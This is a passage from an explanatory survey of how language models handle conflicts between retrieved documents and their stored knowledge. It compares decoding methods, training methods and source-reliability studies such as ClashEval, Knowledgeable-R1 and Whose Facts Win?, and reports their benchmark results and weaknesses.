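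FLAN-T5's small loss on unaltered passages was an early sign of a larger problem with the method, which can pick very improbable words. Suppose the original passage raises the probability of "Germany" from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of "April", a word in the passage, from 0.0001 to 0.02. "Germany" then scores about 1, and "April" scores 0.02 × (0.02 / 0.0001), or 4, so the method picks "April" even though the model gave it a probability of only 2%. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that very small probabilities in the comparison can promote implausible words in this way unless the program first excludes unlikely candidates.

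*Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage and proposed a remedy, DCRD. A small classifier uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one, to predict whether there is a conflict. If it predicts none, the model answers as usual. Otherwise DCRD applies context-aware decoding with an adjustable strength. The results below are for Llama 3 8B, with answers judged by GPT-4o.

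| Method | Altered Natural Questions | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 47.2% | 67.4% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| Context-aware decoding | 56.0% | 51.0% | 72.6% | 55.8% |
| DCRD | 65.3% | 73.4% | 88.9% | 88.0% |

Context-aware decoding raised scores by 9 points on the altered passages but lowered them by 15 to 33 points on the three ordinary question sets. Mistral 7B's score fell even further, from 67.5% to 25.2% on SQuAD. DCRD avoided nearly all of these losses but took almost twice as long per question as context-aware decoding.

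Most of DCRD's advantage seems to come from its classifier, which determines when to leave the model's ordinary decoding unchanged. On a dataset that Zhou and colleagues built themselves, Llama 2 7B scored 77.5% with context-aware decoding, 78.6% with the adjustable strength alone and 81.1% with the classifier as well. The adjustment replaces α with α / (1 + λs), where s is an attention score between 0 and 1 and λ sets its influence. The experiments set both α and λ to 1, so the strength could only vary between 0.5 and 1.

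The published definition of s also appears to be reversed. It measures the share of attention on the model's own output, so a model that put little attention on its document would receive a weaker correction, although the stated aim is a stronger one. This affects the classifier less, because it can learn from the scores in either direction. However, the classifier needs examples of conflict to train on, and accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points when those examples came from a different dataset than the test. All four models in the study date from 2023 or 2024.

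### When the answer is not in the document

In the tests so far, the model only has to copy a name. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Untangle the KNOT*, asked whether models can also draw conclusions from a document that contradicts their memory. In their example, the document places the footballer Lionel Messi at Inter Miami, while the model remembers him at Barcelona. KNOT, their dataset, has three grades of question:

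- **Direct extraction** asks for something in the document, such as Messi's club.
- **Explicit reasoning** spells out the steps, as in a question about the league in which Messi's club plays. The model takes the club from the document but has to remember the league.
- **Implicit reasoning** leaves the steps to the model. To say where Messi lives, it has to work out that his club is a clue.

GPT-3.5 wrote the documents and questions, and human annotators discarded 8% of the questions, which left 5,533 for testing. Some of the implicit questions are debatable. For example, a player probably lives near his club, but a cautious model could reasonably decline to infer that.

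Liu and colleagues compared three remedies on five models from 2023. The first was a prompt that presents the passage as somebody's opinion and tells the model to follow it. The second was context-aware decoding, and the third was fine-tuning on 819 questions with human-written answers and explanations. These are the results for Tulu 13B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

| Method | Direct extraction | Explicit reasoning | Implicit reasoning |
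|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt and decoding | 87.3% | 53.3% | 26.7% |
| Special prompt | 88.8% | 46.8% | 26.7% |
| Context-aware decoding | 91.5% | 44.3% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 93.5% | 56.7% | 31.2% |

Context-aware decoding helped Tulu name Messi's club but made it worse at everything else. On implicit questions, it lowered the scores of all five models by 8 to 16 points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the method weakening memory as a whole. It suppresses the outdated belief that Messi plays for Barcelona, but also the correct knowledge of which league Inter Miami plays in.

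The special prompt was unreliable. Vicuna 7B scored 43 points lower with it on direct extraction, possibly because the prompt did not match the format the model was trained on. Only fine-tuning improved all five models on all three grades. It brought Vicuna 7B roughly level with the untuned Llama 2 70B Chat on direct and explicit questions, but even then no model got more than a third of the implicit questions right.

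### Rewarding faithful answers

Fine-tuning shows a model good answers, and preference training also shows it bad ones. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies preference training to knowledge conflicts, using direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair of answers, DPO adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. In one example, the altered passages describe the English footballer Bobby Moore as an American citizen and Željko Komšić as the American head of state. The question is who heads the country of which Moore is a citizen. The preferred answer is Komšić, and the rejected one is Charles III.

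On single-step questions, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 24% to 74% for Qwen2 7B and from 62% to 92% for Llama 2 7B. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone had almost no effect, which is hard to reconcile with the KNOT results. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised Llama 3 8B from 49% to 65% on Bi and colleagues' benchmark by fine-tuning on other data, so the lack of effect is probably due to the particular set-up.

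Bi and colleagues also found that newer models followed the passages less often. GPT-4o followed them only 12% of the time, and the researchers concluded that advanced models had become too confident in their memory. But the passages were accurate descriptions in which a program had swapped names. Such swaps leave clues, so it is at least as likely that GPT-4o detected the tampering.

The scoring was also strict. An answer failed if it mentioned the original fact alongside the altered one, so a model that reported the passage's claim and then corrected it would have received no credit. Si and colleagues only checked whether the response contained the expected answer, and they measured 52% for GPT-4o on the same kind of question, though their prompts may also have differed.

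Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. GPT-4o wrote 10,000 questions and passages based on Wikidata facts, some with false answers. At first the reward depended only on whether a short answer matched the expected one. The models learned to copy fragments of the passage and lost the ability to write full answers.

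The researchers then required a long answer as well as a short one. To grade the long answer, they replaced the document with it and checked whether the model could reach the right short answer. A long answer that left out or distorted the key fact would fail. With this second reward, the average score of Llama 3 8B on eleven tasks rose from 57% to 74%, above GPT-4o (65%) and slightly above DeepSeek R1 (72%). When the documents came from an actual search, Llama 3 8B improved less, from 45% to 52%, and stayed below GPT-4o (58%).

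More recent studies also reward how a model reaches its answer. *GRACE* (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and found that rewarding right answers alone could make the reasoning less faithful. In the smallest model, the faithfulness score fell from 67.7 to 63.6 even as its answers improved. At all three sizes, adding a reward for each reasoning step that stuck to the document gave better answers and more faithful reasoning than the answer reward alone. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with one text that is sufficient to answer it and one that isn't, and rewards the model for answering from the first and declining to answer when given the second.

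*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains for faithfulness without answer keys. The reward is based on a model's evaluation of whether the context supports the response. This improved results on FaithEval's false passages but slightly reduced accuracy elsewhere.

Developers may have to repeat such training, because other training can work against it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares summaries of sources that confirm a model's views with summaries of sources that oppose them. It attributes unacknowledged departures from the source to alignment training, which is meant to make models helpful and safe.

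### If the document is false

Context-aware decoding would still raise Taiwan to 99.7% if someone had forged the passage to deceive the model. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found that the gap between a model's predictions with and without a document is larger when the document is wrong, but does not depend on whether the model itself is right. A method that responds to this gap by favouring the text therefore favours it most when the text is false. Jiang and colleagues object that these decoding methods treat a trustworthy document as the normal case when it is only a special one.

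The training studies do not answer this objection. Bi and colleagues found that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed after training, and Si and colleagues found no loss of factual knowledge. But neither test gave the models a document, so the results show that the models still knew the facts, not whether they would use them against a false passage. When a passage had been altered, the training rewarded the models for following it rather than what they knew.

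People who hold this view reply that it is the search component's job to find good documents and the model's job to read them. They tend to assume this division in their experiments rather than argue for it. Neeman and colleagues assume a search component that always returns the right passage, and Shi and colleagues write about overriding memory with "reliable and trusted information". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the documents in their main tests had already been filtered.

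This reply is convincing when somebody vouches for the documents, as with a company's own handbook or a contract that a lawyer wants summarised, but it is much weaker for the open web. Search components mainly select for relevance, and the Taiwan passage is relevant to the question of whom the United States fought. Filtering it out would require some knowledge of history, and the most convenient source of that knowledge is often a language model's memory. Li and colleagues account for part of this problem by suggesting that future work rank some sources above the model's memory and others below it.

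*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that a model trained only to resist misleading text can come to distrust accurate text too. *When Context Misleads* (2026) makes the decision to follow the text depend on the user's intent. The model should name Taiwan if the user wants a summary of the altered passage, but Germany if the user wants to know whom the United States actually fought.

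## The view that the model should weigh the text against its own knowledge

Some people want a model to weigh the text against its own knowledge, because a model that always follows its documents discards correct knowledge whenever a document is false. They want the model to answer "Germany" despite the Taiwan passage, but to name Spain as football world champions after reading a report of the 2026 final.

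*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) calls this goal situated faithfulness and measures it by averaging a model's accuracy with correct documents and its accuracy with incorrect ones. The best possible score is usually below 100%, because an incorrect document can't help with a question the model couldn't answer on its own. A model that can answer 47% of the questions on its own can score at most 100% with correct documents and 47% with incorrect ones, for an average of 73.5%.

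### Measuring both kinds of mistake

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) made an early measurement of how often models accept false documents and reject correct ones. They collected nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, years, names and places, with a document for each, and altered the answers in the documents by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. For names, a language model wrote a slight, a significant and a comical variant, so that Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

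One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The original document gives 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document and 30 mg after reading the original. It also answered 45 mg when an altered version gave that dose, but went back to 20 mg when altered versions gave 3 mg or 300 mg.

The table below shows the results for six leading models of the time. The first two columns cover cases where only the model's memory was right, and the last covers cases where only the document was right.

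| Model | Accepted the false document | Kept its own right answer | Accepted the right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 39% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 21% | 79% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o were equally good at accepting corrections, but GPT-4o adopted false answers about twice as often. GPT-4o ranked first on a popular leaderboard in June 2024, so strong general ability did not guarantee good judgement about documents.

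The further a document's altered answer was from a model's own, the less often the model adopted it. When the probability of the model's own answer, a measure of its confidence, was 10 percentage points higher, the model chose the document's answer 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject.

Wu and colleagues based a remedy on this second pattern for the three models whose token probabilities they could read. Their program takes the model's answers with and without the document and keeps the one with the higher average token probability. Comparing percentiles, or each probability's rank within its own set, worked better because the two sets had very different distributions. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the conflicts from 61.5% to 75.4%. Reverting to memory at random, while rejecting the same number of correct documents, would have given 57.5%.

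The remedy cut the share of false documents that GPT-4o accepted from 61% to about 21%, but it raised the share of correct documents that GPT-4o rejected in favor of its own wrong answer from 4% to 17%. (The published rates are half as large because they count both kinds of conflict together.) With the rates given here, the remedy prevents more mistakes than it causes only if the document is wrong in at least a quarter of the conflicts. For Llama 3 8B, the threshold is about half. Few search tools are likely to return documents that are wrong in so many conflicts, and Wu and colleagues warn that errors are more common in their dataset than in ordinary use.

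Real systems also tend to retrieve several documents. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to each question, GPT-4o accepted the false answer 38% of the time instead of 58%, probably because the extra documents did not repeat the false claim. But Claude Opus used the right answer less often, 78% of the time instead of 90%. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 fell steadily as the share of misleading documents increased.

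### One formula for the decoding methods

Wu and colleagues chose between two finished answers. Decoding methods such as context-aware decoding adjust the probabilities at every word, and Jiang and colleagues showed in 2026 that this method and three of its successors are all cases of one formula:

q ∝ p_prior^(1−τ) × p_ctx^τ

As before, p_prior and p_ctx are a word's probabilities without and with the document, and q is the probability the method uses, after rescaling. The number τ sets how much weight the document gets. At τ = 0 the model answers from memory alone, and at τ = 1 it answers as usual with the document in front of it. Values in between blend the two. When τ is above 1, the exponent of p_prior is negative, so the method penalises words the model favours from memory. Context-aware decoding has τ = 1 + α, so its usual setting of α = 1 corresponds to τ = 2.

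In the earlier example, the model gave Germany a probability of 0.8 and Taiwan 0.01 from memory. After reading the altered passage, it gave Germany 0.3 and Taiwan 0.6. At τ = 0.5, Germany scores √(0.8 × 0.3), or 0.49, and Taiwan scores √(0.01 × 0.6), or 0.077.

| τ | Germany's share of the two | Taiwan's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (memory alone) | 99% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.86 | 50% | 50% |
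| 1 (ordinary answer with the document) | 33% | 67% |
| 2 (context-aware decoding) | 0.3% | 99.7% |

The answer flips where the two scores are equal. Memory favours Germany by a factor of 80 and the document favours Taiwan by a factor of 2, so the flip comes at

τ = ln 80 / (ln 80 + ln 2) ≈ 0.86

Any τ below 0.86 gives the right answer here. Now suppose the question is who the football world champions are, and the document correctly reports that Spain won. The model's probabilities are the same as before, with Argentina in place of Germany and Spain in place of Taiwan. The flip is again at 0.86, but this time τ has to be above it, so no fixed value works for both questions. More generally, Jiang and colleagues prove that whenever memory and text favour different answers, the flip lies between 0 and 1, and raising τ past it corrects the model's answer if the text is right and makes it wrong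 if the text is wrong.

In their measurements, as τ rose from 0 to 0.75, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 2% to 71% on correction items but fell from 92% to 18% on resistance items. At τ values of 1.25 and above, it resisted fewer than 1% of the false passages. High values of τ also made answers worse when memory and text agreed. At τ = 2, Qwen2.5 7B stopped too early and wrote "Greenland" for "Greenland shark", and Mistral 7B sometimes produced rows of underscores.

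### Changing the balance at every word

If no fixed τ works, a method has to choose τ case by case. Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench to test whether methods can do this. It starts from 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. Each fact comes with a correct passage and a copy altered by entity substitution. The program checks which facts a model knows, then assembles 400 items each for correction, resistance and agreement, so every model gets its own test.

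Their decoding method, Adaptive Regime Routing, sets τ in two steps before each token:

- **The gate** compares the highest probability the model gives to any token with the document and without it. If the model is more confident with the document, τ will be between 1 and 2. Otherwise it will be between 0 and 1.
- **The strength**, s, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then uses τ = 1 + s or τ = 1 − s, depending on the gate.

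In the Taiwan example, the highest probability is 0.6 with the document and 0.8 without it, so the gate gives more weight to memory. If we count all other candidates as one, s is about 0.36, so τ is about 0.64. Germany then gets 76% of the two answers' combined probability.

The table compares ordinary decoding with Adaptive Regime Routing by the share of exactly right answers.

| Model | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
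|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5% → 75.0% | 4.5% → 33.3% | 64.8% → 76.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3% → 88.0% | 5.3% → 22.5% | 82.8% → 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5% → 85.8% | 1.0% → 15.8% | 86.0% → 88.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5% → 84.3% | 1.8% → 17.0% | 93.8% → 93.8% |

Resistance rose from below 6% to between 16% and 33%, while it stayed below 1% with context-aware decoding. Despite this large relative gain, the models still gave up most of their correct answers. Three of the four models also lost 2 to 4 points on correction. On Natural Questions, where the passages are accurate, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 60% to 48%, though Llama 3 8B gained 5 points. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities.

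The gate is the weak point because it uses confidence in place of truth. The probabilities in the football example are the same as in the Taiwan example, so Adaptive Regime Routing chooses Argentina with the same 76%. A better formula for the strength would not help, because any rule that uses only these probabilities must treat the two cases alike. The gate still does better than chance on TriState-Bench, presumably because models are often less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

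*When Context Misleads* uses the user's instruction as well as the model's probabilities. Its method starts with a trust in the text of 0.9 if the user asks for an answer strictly from the context, and 0.3 if the instruction warns that the context may be misleading. It then adjusts that trust according to the model's confidence in the text's answer and in its own. Before this weighing, the program asks the model the question in three wordings without the document. It uses the answer from memory outright if the wordings mostly agree, memory makes that answer at least three times as likely as the text's answer, and the user's full prompt does not favour the text's answer. On questions with false documents, accuracy rose by as much as 65.4 points. But a user who warns the model about the documents has already done part of the weighing, and most people who type a question into a search tool give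 no such warning.

### Training a model to choose

Unlike decoding methods, which leave the model's weights unchanged, *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) updates them with a reinforcement learning method called Knowledgeable-R1. For each training question, the model writes some answers with the document and others without it, and each answer that exactly matches the correct one earns a reward. The method pools both groups and scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the average. Training then makes the answers with positive scores more probable when the document is present, including those the model wrote without it.

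Suppose the model writes "Germany" four times without the Taiwan passage and "Taiwan" four times with it. Each "Germany" earns a reward of 1 and each "Taiwan" earns 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each "Germany" scores +1 and each "Taiwan" −1. The model learns to say "Germany" even when the passage is in its input. If the passage were instead an accurate report of the 2026 final, "Spain" would score +1 and "Argentina" −1.

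Because documents are right more often than memory in most training data, this scheme alone would teach the model to ignore its memory. Knowledgeable-R1 therefore multiplies the negative scores of answers from memory by a factor that can fall to 0.01, which would reduce the penalty for "Argentina" from −1 to −0.01. The program adjusts the factor during training. Without this adjustment, accuracy fell from 80% to 52% in one test where the model's memory was right and the text was wrong.

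Knowledgeable-R1 takes its training passages from ConFiQA, the benchmark that Bi and colleagues built to teach models to follow altered text, but it marks answers that follow the altered text as wrong. Half of the training passages were accurate and half were false. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 13% to 44% on multi-step questions with one false step in the passage, and from 32% to 90% on the subset it could answer without a document. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only answers written with the document, reached 58% on that subset. On single-step questions, the advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning was much smaller, at 66% against 62.5%.

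Some of the improvement came from the model getting better at recalling the facts or giving them in the expected form, rather than at choosing between sources. After training, it answered 37% of the questions without any document, up from 26%.

Resistance also depended heavily on how many false passages the model met in training:

| False passages in training | Accuracy with right passages | Accuracy with false passages |
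|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.7% | 13.5% |
| 1% | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 73.8% | 29.3% |
| 50% | 75.1% | 43.9% |

The paper takes the small gain at 1% as evidence that the model learns to recognise unreliable text rather than to distrust documents in general. That may be partly true, since accuracy with correct passages also rose. But how much the model resists the text closely follows the training mix, and a developer has to choose that mix without knowing how many of the documents the model is later given will be false.

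### Newer training methods

Two methods from 2026 give the model more detailed feedback than a reward for the final answer. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, have models debate. The model in training answers a question, a stronger model criticises the answer, and a third model decides when to stop, after at most five rounds. Their program, TRACE, collects the right and wrong answers from the debate, then trains the model to make the right ones more probable and the wrong ones less so. The debate happens only during training, so it doesn't slow down the finished model.

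Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Aware Peer Specialization for Robust RAG under Heterogeneous Knowledge Conflicts*, argue that a single teacher gets contradictory lessons from accurate and false documents. Their method, RAPS-DA, trains three copies of the same model as specialists: one for reliable or partly relevant documents, one for contradictory or irrelevant ones and one for false ones. A fourth copy, the student, writes its own answers, and the specialist for the type of document it was given corrects them token by token. After training, the student works alone, without a label for the document's type.

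These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B on the multi-step questions with at most one false step.

| Method | Right document | False document |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 27.7% | 25.9% |
| Document, no training | 65.7% | 13.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 77.6% | 26.9% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.1% | 43.9% |
| TRACE | 90.9% | 47.6% |
| RAPS-DA | 89.3% | 51.5% |

Both newer methods improve on Knowledgeable-R1 in both columns, which suggests that a model can learn to resist false documents without losing the benefit of correct ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, Knowledgeable-R1 beat TRACE on false documents by 55% to 50%. TRACE was also weaker on some questions whose documents mixed useful passages with irrelevant ones.

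The scores count only exact matches, so an incomplete answer is marked wrong even if the model chose the right source. Huang and colleagues noticed that their trained models often did this, writing "Consor" for "Consort of the United Kingdom", and added a penalty for stopping early. Removing the penalty lowered the average score by 4.1 points, while removing the debates lowered it by 2.8. A good part of the apparent improvement in judging sources therefore comes from the models finishing their answers.

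Most of the gains also shrink on unfamiliar material. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B on part of Xie and colleagues' dataset, which none of the methods had used in training. Plain prompting scored 34.3%, Knowledgeable-R1 36.5% and RAPS-DA 42.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture of documents outperformed Knowledgeable-R1, scoring 39.7%.

### Telling the model about the conflict

In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the model three numbers along with the question. The first measures whether the document is on the same topic as the question, and the second whether the facts fit. The third, which they call self-answerability, is the model's estimate of how well it can answer from memory. Small added networks turn the numbers into vectors that go at the start of the input. The method, TCR, adds 0.3% to the size of the model and leaves its original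 weights unchanged.

The third number, self-answerability, had a clear effect. When it was below 0.3, the model replaced its own answer with the document's about 42% of the time, compared with only 4% when it was above 0.7. Ye and colleagues derive a simple rule from this, that the model should trust its memory above 0.7 and otherwise examine the document. The rule is easy to inspect, but it again relies on confidence, here called self-answerability. The second number is harder to interpret because the program calculates it by comparing the document with the question, and a question such as "Whom did the United States fight?" doesn't assert anything the document could contradict.

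The published results are inconsistent. According to the paper's summary, TCR cut the rate at which misleading documents override the model's memory by 29.3 points. But in the detailed results, Llama 3 8B's score on a measure of this, marked "lower is better", rose from 19.5 with plain prompting to 61.9 with TCR. The label is probably reversed, because the paper elsewhere treats a drop in the same measure as a loss, but the size of the change still doesn't match the summary. The most useful result is from a simpler test, in which the model answered Natural Questions using the top page of a Google search. TCR scored 54.8% with Llama 3 8B and 53.7% with Qwen3 8B, 3 to 4 points above the best rival method for each model.

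Other researchers intervene inside the model. Some adjust attention heads, the components through which each token draws on earlier ones, to change how strongly the text influences the answer. IRCAN, one of the methods that Ye and colleagues used for comparison, instead finds the neurons that respond to the context and changes their weight. With Llama 3 8B, it raised the share of gaps in memory that a document filled from 42% to 68%, almost as much as TCR did. But strengthening these neurons makes the model follow the text and does not by itself help it recognize when to stop following it.

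### When memory is confidently wrong

This approach may fail when a model is sure of something false. Wu and colleagues' news questions test this well because most of the answers were too recent for the models to have learned. Without a document, Llama 3 8B got 7% of them right but gave its answers an average probability of 61%. GPT-4o got 9% right, with an average probability of 47%. Over all six subjects, Llama 3 8B was right 23% of the time, with an average probability of 73%. This overconfidence helps explain why the correction by percentiles made Llama 3 8B reject 38% of the right documents on questions it had got wrong.

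Further training can also make a model rely too heavily on its memory. *ChipLingo* (2026) describes a model trained on the software that engineers use to design computer chips. Afterwards, the model tended to ignore retrieved documents, and its answers could be less accurate with a correct document than with none. The remedy was to train it on examples with correct, irrelevant and incomplete documents, so that it practised using both the text and its memory.

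One reply is to calibrate confidence better, as Wu and colleagues did with percentiles. This corrects general overconfidence, but an outdated fact still ranks high among a model's answers if the model is very confident in it. Supporters of training have a stronger reply, because their rewards depend on whether an answer is right, regardless of the model's confidence. Knowledgeable-R1 also gives answers based on the text a second score by comparing them with one another, to keep the model from relying on outdated memory when, say, a country has moved its capital. RAPS-DA puts extra weight on tokens where the student is confident but its specialist disagrees, which are the mistakes that ordinary training corrects most slowly.

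These measures can correct confident errors that appear in the training set, but not those that arise when a fact changes after training ends, because no reward has ever contradicted the old answer. At most, a model could learn which kinds of fact tend to change. It could tell from the wording of a question that an answer about the current world champions will eventually be out of date, while an answer about whom the United States fought in 1917 will not. The ConFiQA scores don't show whether the trained models do this, because they combine results on lasting facts with results on changeable ones, such as who heads a country.

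Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their gate reduces a document's credibility to a single number. It does not account for how reliable the source is or whether other evidence agrees with the document, and they suggest a richer estimate of credibility as the next step.

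## The view that the reliability of the source should decide

The decoding method of Jiang and colleagues treats a newspaper's report of the 2026 World Cup final and an anonymous post about it alike if both have the same effect on the model's probabilities. People who hold the third view want models to consider who wrote each one and when, as a human reader would. Their case is strongest when two claims are equally plausible. If a model learned nothing about a person in training, and one document says the person was born in 1961 while another says 1963, the source and date of each document are often the only evidence for choosing between them.

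Many users share this view. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 American users of language models. More than half agreed that a model should change its answer more for a more reliable source, and more than half said they would trust a model less if it did not.

### Invented facts from invented sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tests which sources models favour, using facts that no model could have memorised. The researchers took 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one attribute at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters. A program changed numbers by up to 20% or by a fixed amount. For attributes with many possible values, such as a profession, Qwen2.5 72B generated alternatives. One of the researchers checked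 all the changes by hand. This produced 7,440 conflict pairs, each with two descriptions that differ in a single detail.

The sources are fictional too, so a model's bias for or against a real newspaper's politics can't affect the result. The four types are government agencies (the civil registry of an invented town), newspapers (the Melvidra News Press), social media users (@GrantedMortal7505) and private individuals (Matthew Chen).

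The model reads both descriptions as tables and has to choose answer A or answer B. Schuster and colleagues recorded the probability of each answer, first without naming any sources and then with a source above each table. The preference for the source of answer A is

source preference = p(A with sources named) − p(A without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 62% when A's table is attributed to a government agency and B's to a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the original probability removes any preference for the answer itself. Models also tend to favour a particular position in the input, so every pair appears in both orders.

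The study covers 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, all from 2024 or 2025. Every model preferred a claim with a named source to one without. Eleven of the 13 preferred both governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and the combined ranking put governments first and newspapers second. The order hardly changed when the models could also answer that the question was unanswerable.

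Between two sources of the same type, all 13 models tended to side with the more popular one, meaning the newspaper with the larger circulation or the social media user with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

The models' stated preferences did not always match their behavior. Schuster and colleagues also asked each model directly which of two sources was more credible, without giving it a conflict to resolve. Across 15 contrasts and 13 models, the stated preference was stronger than the actual one and pointed the same way in 139 of 195 cases. It pointed the opposite way in 38. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favored younger people when resolving conflicts but named older people as more credible when asked. A developer who wants to know which sources a model favors should therefore test it on conflicts instead of asking it.

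### Repetition can reverse the ranking

Schuster and colleagues next set one government agency against social media users whose claim appeared more than once. They compared three arrangements to test whether models respond to how many people make a claim or to how many times the text appears.

| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference | Which side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
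| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
| Two users, named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |

A second independent witness adds evidence for a claim, but a second copy of the same statement does not. Yet the models largely ignored the second user when there was only one table, and switched sides when one user's table appeared twice. They also favored a repeated table with no source over one from a named source. People show a similar weakness, called the illusory truth effect, in which they rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before.

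This is a practical problem because a false claim is easy to copy to several websites. Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and disregard repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking.

Schuster and colleagues therefore tried fine-tuning. They made two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a "teacher" that stays as it is and a "student" that learns from it. The teacher sees each conflict without repetition. The student sees it both with and without, and training minimises

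loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term preserves the student's existing preferences. The second trains the student to answer a conflict containing repeated text as the teacher would without the repetition. The training data contained only newspapers and private individuals as sources, while the test used governments and social media users.

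| Contrast in the test | Effect of repetition | Preference for the government without repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

The effect of repetition fell by up to 79.2%, and the student kept at least 72.5% of the original preference. Before training, repetition influenced this model about ten times as much as the difference between a government and a social media user did. Afterwards, the government's advantage was slightly larger than the effect of repetition, so the model should still narrowly favor the government when one table from the social media user is repeated.

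These figures come from one small model and partly reflect a prompt that asks it to consider credibility. The repeated tables were also exact copies, which a program could delete. False claims on the web usually recur in different words, and nobody has shown that the training works on those. The training could also go too far, because the trained model treated two users with separate tables more like two users sharing one. That is right if the users copied each other but wrong if they found the information independently.

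### Real news sites

A government agency is easy to tell apart from an anonymous account, so models' preference for institutions may not mean that they can tell good sources from bad when a search returns several news sites of varying quality, as it often does. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this harder case with 132 real news sites, half above and half below a cut-off on a reliability score that combines several published ratings.

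The test began with a question that has a numerical answer, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984. After the model answered, the researchers told it that one of the sites gave a particular figure and asked it to answer again. The figure was the true value multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, regardless of which site they named. A model that weighs reliability should move further from its first answer when the site is reliable.

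The 13 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, barely gave more weight to reliable sites. When two sites gave the same figure for the same question, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable site 51% or 52% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Larger and newer models were better at accepting helpful figures and rejecting harmful ones, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

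A site's popularity affected the models about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. The rank correlation with the size of the change was 0.07 for popularity and 0.03 for reliability, where 1 would mean that the change followed the ranking of the sites perfectly. Even a sensible model would not reach 1, because a model that already knows the answer shouldn't change it for any site. In 28% of the trials the models were right and kept their answer, which lowers both correlations but doesn't explain why the one for popularity is larger. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn popularity as a shortcut for trustworthiness.

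The models may have discounted the claims because they had only the user's word for what a site had said. To test this, the researchers presented the figure to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini as something a web search had returned, and the results were similar.

Asking the models to rate each site's reliability before answering again helped somewhat. Their ratings correlated moderately with the published ones (0.41). The changes in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but at only 0.09 with the published ones. The models thus misjudged many of the sites and did not fully act on their own judgements.

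*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), however, found that a preference for a source can completely override the content. These preferences depended on the model, the task and the way the source was presented, which may explain part of the contrast with the news sites. The source is the only basis a model has for resolving the conflicts in *Whose Facts Win?*, whereas the models in Ashkinaze and colleagues' test had already given their own answer.

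### When the newer claim should win

A date can settle a conflict that a ranking of sources can't. For example, two equally reliable newspapers may name different world champions because one article is older. But a newer claim is better evidence only if the fact could have changed, so a model that relies on dates must first judge whether it could have. ConflictBank's claims with future dates are a poor test of this judgement because many of them don't contradict the older fact.

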